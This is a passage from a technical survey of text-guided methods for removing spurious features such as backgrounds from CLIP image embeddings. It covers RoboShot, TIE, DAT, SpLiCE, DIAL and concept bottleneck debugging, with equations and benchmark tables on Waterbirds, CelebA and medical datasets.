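Amplification helps on Waterbirds, but on its own it lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and the X-rays. With ALIGN on Waterbirds, removal is the step that lowers worst-group accuracy, and the full method also cuts average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues plotted ALIGN's text embeddings and found the harmful directions indistinguishable from the helpful ones. Removing a background direction from ALIGN's embeddings therefore probably removes much of the information about the bird as well.

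The method also needs a good language model. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% using ChatGPT's answers but between 32.4% and 39.9% using answers from Flan-T5, GPT-2 or LLaMA. RoboShot didn't always beat unedited CLIP with these weaker models, although Adila and colleagues say that it does. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, all three lowered worst-group accuracy from unedited CLIP's 82.1%, in one case to 71.9%.

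Even words that name the right concept can give a poor direction. When Adila and colleagues used only the words "land" and "water" on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 31.5%. They suspected that the embedding of "land" also encodes things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle. So they asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged the embeddings, hoping that the unrelated parts would cancel. Worst-group accuracy then reached 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

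### When an image edit is really a text edit

RoboShot changes only the image embeddings but, as with any fixed projection, editing only the class vectors would give exactly the same predictions. Amplification doesn't alter this, because it is also multiplication by a symmetric matrix. Let the columns of $V$ be the harmful directions and those of $U$ the helpful ones. Apart from rescaling, the score of a class vector $w$ becomes

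$$w \cdot (I + UU^\top)(I - VV^\top)\,x = \left[(I - VV^\top)(I + UU^\top)\,w\right] \cdot x$$

Everything in the square brackets comes from text. Rescaling an image embedding multiplies all its class scores by the same number, so it can't change which class scores highest.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) object in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* that methods which edit only the text risk misaligning it with the images. For a fixed matrix, however, editing the text gives the same prediction as editing the images. If RoboShot and the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues give different answers, either their matrices must differ or they must treat the class vectors differently afterwards. Rescaling the class vectors can favour one class, because a vector that the projection has shortened more is scaled up more.

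Editing the image embeddings can still be useful for other purposes. For example, rescaling them changes the order of search results. The equivalence also fails when the edit varies from image to image, because no single change to the class vectors can reproduce it.

### Shifting images according to their background

Lu and colleagues use such an edit in TIE (text prompt based image embedding translation). They shift the embeddings of images with water backgrounds by one vector and those of images with land backgrounds by another, instead of applying the same projection to every image.

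They derive the best shift from a simple model in which an embedding has a background coordinate, a bird coordinate and some noise. Write $a = 1$ for water and $a = -1$ for land, and $y = 1$ for waterbirds and $y = -1$ for landbirds. The coordinates follow normal distributions:

$$x_{\text{background}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_a^2), \qquad x_{\text{bird}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

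Let $w$ be the waterbird vector minus the landbird vector, $\mu_{y,a}$ the average embedding of a group and $\Sigma$ the covariance. If we shift all images with background $a$ by $v_a$, the accuracy of a group is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{y\, w \cdot (\mu_{y,a} + v_a)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a given background, a shift that helps waterbirds hurts landbirds. The sum of their accuracies is greatest when the decision boundary lies halfway between the average scores of the two kinds of bird:

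$$w \cdot v_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_{1,a} + \mu_{-1,a})$$

Both kinds then have the same accuracy on that background, so this also maximizes the lower of the two accuracies. Lu and colleagues' theorem gives the solution $v_a = (-a, 0, \dots, 0)$, which cancels the average background coordinate. Many other shifts satisfy the condition for a particular classifier, because it constrains just the dot product $w \cdot v_a$, but only their solution satisfies it for every $w$.

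In a real embedding nobody knows which coordinate is the background, so Lu and colleagues use text instead. They embed "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background", and scale the results to length one. Call these vectors $t_a$. The size of the shift is the average dot product between $t_a$ and the images with that background:

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda_a t_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}[x \cdot t_a]$$

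Using each image's own dot product instead of the average would make this a projection. Strictly, the average should give both kinds of bird equal weight, which requires class labels. Lu and colleagues use the plain average because their tests on Waterbirds found no significant difference between the averages for the two kinds. These tests don't prove the averages are equal, but when Lu and colleagues varied $\lambda_a$ directly, their estimate was close to the best value.

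TIE requires knowing the true background of every test image. A variant called TIE\* predicts it from whichever of the two background prompts is closer to the image.

Lu and colleagues argue that a shift copes better than a projection with a badly described background. In their comparison, $w$ is $(1, \beta)$ and the background prompt points along $(1, \alpha)$, so $\alpha$ measures how much of the bird has got into the description. Their formula for projection can't be right, because for $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ it gives an accuracy of 98%, when the bird coordinate alone allows at most 84%. (All coordinates have variance one here.) If we redo the calculation for $\beta = 2$, the worst groups compare as follows:

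| Worst-group accuracy in the model | Unedited | Projection | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact description ($\alpha = 0$) | 67% | 84% | 81% |
| Poor description ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 67% | 67% | 73% |

Projection is slightly better with an exact description, but a poor description eliminates its entire gain. This supports Lu and colleagues' main point. They also compared TIE with RoboShot on Waterbirds using many background descriptions, and TIE's results depended less on the wording.

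### TIE\* as a correction to the class scores

Expanding the dot product shows what TIE\* does to a prediction. For an image with inferred background $\hat{a}$, the score of class $k$ is

$$w_k \cdot (x - \lambda_{\hat{a}} t_{\hat{a}}) = w_k \cdot x - \lambda_{\hat{a}}\,(w_k \cdot t_{\hat{a}})$$

The last term depends only on the class and the inferred background. TIE\* therefore gives the same predictions as ordinary zero-shot CLIP with a fixed correction to each class score, chosen according to the background. With two classes, this means using one threshold for pictures with water and another for pictures with land.

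We can roughly estimate the size of the effect from the cosine similarities that Chuang and colleagues measured between bird and background prompts. Suppose that $\lambda_a$ is 0.2 for both backgrounds. On water, the waterbird score falls by 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.140 and the landbird score by 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.132, so waterbirds lose 0.008 relative to landbirds. On land, the waterbird score falls by 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.130 and the landbird score by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150, so waterbirds gain 0.020. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, a change of 0.020 multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about seven.

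A threshold can't change how the images it applies to are ranked. If a landbird on water has a higher waterbird score than a waterbird on water, no threshold will classify both correctly. Differences within a background category, such as between ocean and lake, also still affect the scores as much as before.

### Results on five datasets

Lu and colleagues tested TIE on Waterbirds, CelebA, the COVID-19 X-rays, the FMoW satellite images and the ISIC skin lesion photographs. In ISIC, coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions but never beside malignant ones, so a model can mistake a patch for a sign that the lesion is harmless. The attribute is gender for the X-rays and world region for FMoW. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The results for both medical datasets are from BiomedCLIP.

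| Dataset and backbone | Zero-shot | Calibrated projection | RoboShot | TIE | TIE\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 58.6 | 45.2 | 78.8 | 61.6 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 64.8 | 26.6 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 77.7 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 82.0 |
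| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 21.4 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| COVID-19 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 52.2 | 50.2 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 20.2 | 19.8 |

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reprints these results with a few errors. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, it lists 60.8% for calibrated projection and 69.6% for RoboShot, but the gaps it lists beside them are consistent with the 64.8% and 26.6% above.

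TIE has the best worst-group accuracy in every row except ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. But it needs the attribute of every test image, so TIE\* is the fairer comparison with methods that use only text. TIE\* also does well on CelebA and ISIC. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy is only three points higher than calibrated projection's, and its average accuracy is lower (79.0% against 86.3%). With ResNet-50, it does slightly worse than unedited CLIP.

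On ISIC, TIE\* raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points and average accuracy from 70.2% to 71.7%. Calibrated projection halves worst-group accuracy there, so a text edit that works on birds can reduce accuracy on medical images. The COVID-19 results are much less certain because the groups seem to be tiny. For example, the accuracies 44.83% and 52.17% match 13 out of 29 and 12 out of 23. If those are the group sizes, a single X-ray changes a group's accuracy by three or four points. On FMoW, no method in the table gains more than about two points.

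### When the guessed background is wrong

With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, using guessed backgrounds instead of the true ones lowers worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Lu and colleagues attribute most of TIE\*'s failures to wrong guesses, which shift an image's embedding in the wrong direction. In the numerical example, the waterbird score of a duck in a forest should rise by 0.020 relative to the landbird score. If CLIP mistakes the background for water, the relative score falls by 0.008 instead.

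These mistakes may be most common when the bird and background don't match, which is where CLIP already does badly. A duck probably makes a picture more similar to "a photo with a water background", for the same reason that water makes a picture more similar to "waterbird". On CelebA, where CLIP presumably recognises gender well, TIE and TIE\* perform almost identically with two of the three backbones.

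Lu and colleagues improved the results by training a small ResNet-18 to recognise the background from 100 to 1,000 labelled images and using its predictions in place of CLIP's. Worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 rose almost linearly with the accuracy of these predictions, and with 1,000 labelled images it nearly matched the result for true backgrounds. Improving the prompts is easier but helps less. Averaging five descriptions of each background raised TIE\* from 61.2% to 65.0% with ViT-B/32 and from 34.1% to 38.6% with ResNet-50, but had no effect with ViT-L/14.

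An attribute that no prompt names can still interfere, even when the prompt describes the background correctly. Lu and colleagues show this with a Waterbirds picture that has a prominent watermark. After a shift based on the water prompt, a heat map showed that the model's attention still wasn't focused on the bird. It was when they used the prompt "a photo with a watermark" instead.

### Adding reference images

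Density-aware translation (DAT) uses images as well as text. It changes the scores and leaves the embeddings unchanged. For each group, it compares the test image with a prompt such as "a photo of a landbird in water" and with a small set of reference images from that group. If the image looks unusual for the group, DAT lowers the image's score for that group.

To measure how unusual an image is, DAT finds its $k$ nearest neighbours among the group's reference images. Write $d_k(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to the $k$-th nearest of them, and $d_k(o)$ for the same distance from a neighbour $o$. Then

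$$D_{y,a}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}, \qquad \text{score}_{y,a}(x) = \frac{x \cdot w_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}(x) + \varepsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

where $w_{y,a}$ is the embedding of the group prompt and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $D$ is about 1 for a typical member of the group and larger for an outlier. DAT picks the class with the highest score, after also computing for each class an average over its backgrounds.

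The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the reference images affect the score. DAT uses $\gamma = 10$ on Waterbirds, which divides the score of an image with $D = 1.1$ by about 2.6. An image's cosine similarities with two bird prompts rarely differ by a factor that large, so the method probably behaves more like a nearest-neighbour classifier on labelled images than like a text-based edit.

DAT\* is the variant that uses text to identify the attribute. Like TIE\*, it compares images with the background prompts and needs no background labels. Unlike TIE\*, it still needs class labels, because it sorts the reference images by class. In the paper, these images come from the training or validation data, where class labels are available. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

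| Dataset and backbone | DAT | DAT\* |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 75.1 / 80.4 | 64.0 / 82.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 83.3 / 89.6 | 79.8 / 87.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 75.1 / 83.8 | 63.7 / 82.7 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.5 / 87.1 | 78.5 / 87.1 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 84.9 / 86.5 | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 80.8 / 87.1 | 78.5 / 88.3 |
| COVID-19 | 65.2 / 75.7 | 72.4 / 74.3 |
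| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 27.8 / 31.2 | 18.6 / 29.6 |

DAT\*'s advantage over TIE\* is largest for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, at nearly 30 points. With ViT-B/32 on CelebA, DAT\* is four points worse than TIE\* and no better than unedited CLIP. On the X-rays, DAT\* beats DAT despite using less information, which is another reason to distrust small differences there. On FMoW, guessing the region lowers worst-group accuracy by nine points, to almost the same level as the unedited model's 18.1%.

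*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* edits each image separately, without a background label. It tests whether CLIP would give the same answer if the object were in a different setting. In a vision transformer, the image embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from the image's patches. The method compares every patch with the class prompts. Patches that match a class count mainly as object, and the rest count mainly as background. Two weighted averages then give one embedding for the object and one for the background.

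The method combines the object embedding with other backgrounds and subtracts the score that the original background gets on its own. The new backgrounds can come from a separate collection of scene photographs, from other images in the same batch, or from text descriptions of scenes. All three variants use the class prompts to find the object, which could bring the original bias back in. If a patch of lake resembles "waterbird", the method will treat it partly as bird.

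### Directions from text and directions from images

Text directions can be useful for cleaning image embeddings despite the modality gap between image and text embeddings. If every text embedding differed from the matching image embedding by the same vector, subtracting one text embedding from another would cancel that vector, and the difference between "water background" and "land background" would apply to images unchanged. CLIP-Lite and RoboShot use such differences, which partly protects them from the gap. TIE uses whole text embeddings, so, like the projection without calibration, it can favour one class on every background.

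Subtraction can't help if water shifts text embeddings and image embeddings in different directions. Lu and colleagues suspect this mismatch in the ResNet-50, where TIE reaches only 53.0% on Waterbirds even when given the true backgrounds. But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because calibrated projection also depends on text directions and reaches 64.8% with the same backbone.

In Lu and colleagues' model, the best shift is minus the average image embedding for a given background, with both kinds of bird weighted equally. The text prompt is a substitute for this average. The equal weighting is essential because, in the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land. If bird and background add up in the embedding, the difference between the unweighted averages for water and land contains 84% of the difference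 between a waterbird and a landbird, so removing it would remove most of what the classifier needs. Equal weights cancel out the birds, but using them requires knowing both the bird and the background in every picture used.

Gerych and colleagues found, in an appendix to *WRING Out The Bias*, that directions averaged from labelled images worked better than directions from text. The labelled set can be small, but it has to include the rare combinations. DAT uses 56 reference images per group on Waterbirds, including every waterbird on land in the training set.

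## Can an image embedding be rewritten as a list of words and the unwanted words deleted?

Projection and translation both need a direction for the unwanted concept, and that direction may contain part of the bird. An alternative is to first write the whole embedding as a sum of concepts. For a picture of a duck among bamboo, this would be some amount of "duck" plus some amount of "bamboo". We could then delete "bamboo" and rebuild the embedding from what remains. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) does this with ordinary words and no training.

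### How SpLiCE turns an embedding into words

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a web dataset used to train many CLIP models. It contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases, minus near-duplicates (pairs with cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases whose embedding is close to the average of their two words' embeddings.

Because of the modality gap, positive combinations of word embeddings don't come close to image embeddings. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length one. To see what this removes from images, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed $\mu_{\text{img}}$ itself and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that the subtraction mostly removes the information that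 the input is a photograph.

Write $z$ for the centred image embedding and let the columns of $C$ be the centred word embeddings. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as $z$. That search is impractical, so it solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i$$

The first term measures the mismatch. The second penalises the total weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, their average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring.

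The rebuilt embedding is $Cw + \mu_{\text{img}}$, rescaled to length one. To delete a word, one sets its weight to zero before this step.

An invented example with four words shows how the weights come about. Suppose that "bamboo" and "forest" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, that all other pairs of words are perpendicular, and that $\lambda = 0.2$. For a picture of a duck among bamboo, the solution might be:

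| Word | Dot product with the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| duck | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| bamboo | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| forest | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| beach | 0.10 | 0 |

"Duck" gets a weight equal to its dot product minus the penalty. "Beach" gets zero weight because its dot product is smaller than the penalty. "Bamboo" and "forest" overlap, so they split the weight for the background. For "bamboo", subtracting its own weight and the overlap times the weight of "forest" from its dot product leaves 0.68 − 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20, which equals the penalty.

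The weights depend on which words are in the list, and the list varies from image to image. No fixed change to the class vectors can therefore reproduce a deletion, although one could reproduce RoboShot's projection.

Averaging the weights over a class can also reveal a bias. In the Waterbirds training set, "bamboo" has an average weight of 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, the average weights are 0.010 and 0.008, respectively.

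### Deleting "glasses" from photographs of faces

Bhalla and colleagues tested deletion on CelebA by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They then measured how well linear probes, which take the word weights as input, could still recognise glasses and gender. Deletion should make the probes worse at recognising glasses but not gender.

| Accuracy | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
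| Zero-shot, plain CLIP | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after deletion | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE after deletion | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Zero-shot accuracy on glasses falls by 22 points, three from rewriting the embedding as a list of words and 19 from the deletion. Each step lowers zero-shot accuracy on gender by one point. The probe's accuracy falls by 29 points on glasses and four on gender, a larger side effect, perhaps because glasses and gender are correlated in CelebA.

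The probe result is good evidence that deletion suppresses the concept of glasses, but it doesn't show that the concept is erased from the list. Bhalla and colleagues treat deleting a word as equivalent to zeroing its weights in a probe that has already been trained. A probe trained after the deletion could learn to use other words, such as "sunglasses", which a vocabulary of 15,000 entries probably includes.

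Rewriting can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397, a set of scenes, but from 0.92 to 0.83 on the objects in VOC 2007. The rebuilt embeddings often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors did. Bhalla and colleagues think the words capture the content of a picture but miss "non-semantic" information.

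Losing this remainder may help the deletion, because anything about glasses that no word captured is lost with it. Subtracting the deleted words from the original embedding instead would preserve more of the picture, but also any trace of glasses in the remainder.

### When a concept has no word, or too many

In the bamboo example, deleting the word "bamboo" removes only part of the concept. The weighted sum's component along the "bamboo" direction falls from 0.48 to 0.18, and all of the remainder comes from "forest". If the vocabulary had lacked "bamboo", "forest" would have received a weight of 0.48, and the component along "bamboo" would have been 0.29, with no "bamboo" entry for the user to delete.

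To remove land backgrounds from the embeddings of Waterbirds images, Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". A linear probe's accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while its accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 0.98 to 0.97. They don't give results for the two groups with water backgrounds. Since they deleted only words for land, the words for water could still mislead the probe about landbirds over water.

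The list of words can also leave out the bird, because many ImageNet classes are species whose names don't fit into one or two common words, such as "red-breasted merganser", a kind of duck. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised ImageNet accuracy considerably.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, prove that a fixed vocabulary can make errors unavoidable. Suppose that the image embeddings, one per row of $A$, are exact combinations of $k$ true concepts with weights $Z^*$. If even the best combinations of vocabulary words miss those concepts by at least $\delta$, then

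$$\min_{Z}\ \lVert A - Z C^\top \rVert_F \ \ge\ \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th largest singular value.

The theorem probably has little bearing on SpLiCE, however. The 15,000 word embeddings almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so some combination of them reproduces any concept exactly and $\delta$ is zero. SpLiCE matches plain CLIP's zero-shot accuracy when it can use 512 words per image. The error arises because the list has to be short and its weights positive. A concept missing from the vocabulary is therefore less likely to vanish than to be split into small weights on many related words, which makes it hard to find and delete.

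### Learning the concepts from images and using text to choose among them

Zhao and colleagues avoid the fixed vocabulary by learning 50 concepts from the image embeddings. They start with a singular value decomposition, which finds the 50 perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. These directions usually mix several themes, so the method rotates them to maximise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{50}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i\ell}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right]$$

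where $z_{i\ell}$ is the weight of concept $\ell$ in image $i$. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared weights. It is large when a concept is strong in a few images and nearly absent from the rest. On ImageNet, this rotation (called Varimax) turned a direction that mixed furniture and animals into one for butterflies feeding on flowers.

Zhao and colleagues find the concepts without text and use text only to identify the spurious ones. For Waterbirds, they compare each concept with sentences of the form "A {bird} with a {background} background." If the best matches share a background but name different birds, they treat the concept as spurious and set its weight to zero. Because the 50 concept directions are perpendicular, this is equivalent to applying the same fixed projection to every image.

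Their results show the effect of each step separately. Each cell for Waterbirds and CelebA gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent. iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, and its spurious attribute is the location. Recall is the share of each species' images that are correctly identified, averaged over species.

| ViT-B/32 embeddings | Waterbirds | CelebA | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam recall |
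|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 / 84.8 | 74.2 / 81.2 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 39.0 / 85.5 | 74.9 / 78.1 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 60.7 / 89.6 | 75.1 / 82.6 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

On Waterbirds, deletion accounts for nearly all of the 22.6-point gain in worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it adds only 0.2 points, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy ends up wider than for the original embeddings (7.5 points against 7.0). The CelebA figures aren't comparable with most other papers' because the spurious attribute here is eyeglasses, not gender.

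Zhao and colleagues count iWildCam as a success because accuracy tripled, but the edit may only have made the model choose a common species more often. The edited embeddings have about the same recall as a classifier that always names the same species, which would be 1/182, or 0.55%.

### Sparse autoencoders and DIAL

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a much larger dictionary. From an embedding $x$ it computes

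$$z = \text{act}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function "act" makes most entries of $z$ zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, called features, and $z$ contains their weights. The trained network processes each image in a single pass, whereas SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for each one.

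An autoencoder's features have no names. Each could be named after the word with the most similar embedding, but many features of an autoencoder trained on CLIP respond only to images or only to text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call this a "split dictionary". They train the autoencoder on matched images and captions, with a penalty that encourages an image and its caption to use the same features.

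DIAL uses a sparse autoencoder to find and remove spurious directions (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, ICLR 2026). Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, so the one for ViT-B/32 has 4,096.

The method begins by sorting the images with text, using a prompt such as "a photo of a male" and its negation. It then gives feature $j$ the score

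$$S_j = \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{without}}\right)\cos(f_j, t)$$

where the first factor is the difference in the feature's average weight between the two sets of images, $f_j$ is its direction and $t$ is the text embedding of the attribute. DIAL keeps the highest-scoring features until they make up a chosen share of the total score.

It edits only images that seem out of place, either because they lie closer to the centre of a different predicted class or because their nearest neighbours have a different predicted class. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen features, the edit is

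$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} - \lambda\, QQ^\top \hat{x}$$

The strength $\lambda$ was 0.9 on Waterbirds and 0.2 on ISIC. DIAL chooses $\lambda$ and other settings by checking how close the edited images come to matching two opposing prompts equally well. The edit is designed to suppress the concept, leaving part of it in the selected images and all of it in the others.

Yalavarthi and colleagues also tried setting the features' weights to zero, as SpLiCE does with words, and found projection much more effective. The bamboo example suggests this is because projecting out the "bamboo" direction also removes the part of "forest" that points the same way. But projection can also damage useful features with similar directions.

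The text embedding $t$ was almost unnecessary. Leaving the cosine out of the score changed worst-group accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every dataset tested, while using only the cosine lowered that accuracy from 68.7% to 50.3% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. Text therefore helps mainly by sorting the images, and the features' resemblance to words matters little. Split dictionaries may partly explain this.

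The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. DIAL+ is a variant that doesn't need the user to name the attribute. It removes the features whose deletion most often changes the predicted class among the out-of-place images. The TIE\* results are from Lu and colleagues. For CelebA with ViT-L/14, Yalavarthi and colleagues list 84.6% for TIE\* instead of 82.0%, but 84.6% is Lu and colleagues' figure for TIE, which uses the true attributes.

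| Dataset and backbone | Zero-shot | TIE\* | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 61.6 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 82.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| COVID-19 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.2 |

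DIAL does well on CelebA, on ISIC and on Waterbirds with the larger backbone. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it does worse than TIE\* and slightly worse than the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues, which reaches 55.0%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. On the X-rays, an increase from 44.8% to 48.3% would be one more correct answer if the group has 29 images.

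Much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from choosing which images to edit. With ViT-L/14, DIAL+ reached 69.2% when it edited only the out-of-place images and 51.6% when it edited every image. DIAL needs no labels, but it chooses images using class centres and neighbours, so it can't edit a single image without a collection of others from the task.

The results also depend on the autoencoder. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, three types gave worst-group accuracies of 41.5%, 56.0% and 68.7%. On the X-rays, two of the three gave worst-group accuracies of 20.7% and 34.5%, both lower than unedited CLIP's. Poor reconstruction seems to be one cause. In another comparison on Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.2% and then to 82.0% as the reconstruction loss fell from 0.44 to 0.075 and then to 0.019. The highest of these is close to unedited CLIP's 83.7%.

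### Classifiers built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. When the model is built on CLIP, each score measures how well the image matches the concept's text. A user can then see which concepts the classifier uses and delete one by removing its score.

*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses text to reduce such a classifier's reliance on concepts specific to a particular visual domain. In its framework, LanCE, a language model writes descriptions of domains that the classifier hasn't seen, and CLIP's text embeddings of these descriptions are used in place of images from those domains. During training, a penalty called the domain descriptor orthogonality regulariser reduces the effect of domain-specific concepts on the prediction.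 This penalty can be added to different kinds of concept-based model. Zeng and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar domains across seven benchmarks, three of which they introduced.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, identify two problems with deleting concepts from a trained classifier. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information as the deleted ones, and the classifier may have relied on the deleted concepts so heavily that it can't do the task without them.

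The first problem should be worse in a bottleneck model than in SpLiCE, because a bottleneck model would use the dot products as scores, which don't divide the background among the concepts. In the bamboo example, deleting "bamboo" would leave "forest" with its full score of 0.68.

Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to pick the spurious concepts in a CLIP-based bottleneck model, and repeated the experiment with a language model picking instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift is another dataset with known spurious correlations.

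| Method | Waterbirds, people | Waterbirds, language model | MetaShift, people | CelebA, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 6.5 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 22.2 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 51.3 |

Deletion alone lowers worst-group accuracy in every column. These classifiers use only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra think this makes them sensitive to losing any one. Deletion helped slightly in PIP-Net, which isn't based on CLIP and learns 100 to 200 concepts from image patches.

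After background concepts are deleted, ordinary retraining leads the classifier to rely on other background concepts. Before the deletion, the most important concepts for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake", and those for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". Afterward, "water" and "bamboo" took their place. Only the final layer was retrained, so both words must already have been among the available concepts.

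CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, uses the deleted concepts to decide how much each training image should count. It makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between bird and background. A second classifier sees an image's label and its scores on the deleted concepts, and estimates the probability $\eta$ that they came from the shuffled copy. The image then gets the weight

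$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach gets a low weight because that combination is more common in the real data than in the shuffled copy, while a waterbird on grass gets a high weight. CBDebug also blends some of the low-weight images with generated pictures of a deleted concept, so an image of a waterbird on water might be blended with one of bamboo. In effect, CBDebug uses the words the user wanted to delete in place of the background labels that Sagawa and colleagues' method requires.

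On Waterbirds and CelebA, the weights alone did slightly better than the full method. The results also varied a lot between runs. CBDebug's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points for the Waterbirds classifiers that people corrected.

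## Can a described concept be removed inside the image encoder?

A concept dictionary has to separate the bird from the background after the image encoder has combined them into one vector. Inside the encoder they may still be partly separate, because a vision transformer builds its embedding by adding the outputs of many components. If some components mostly carry the background, we could switch those off and keep the others. Comparing each component's output with sentences can help us find the ones to switch off.

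### The image embedding as a sum

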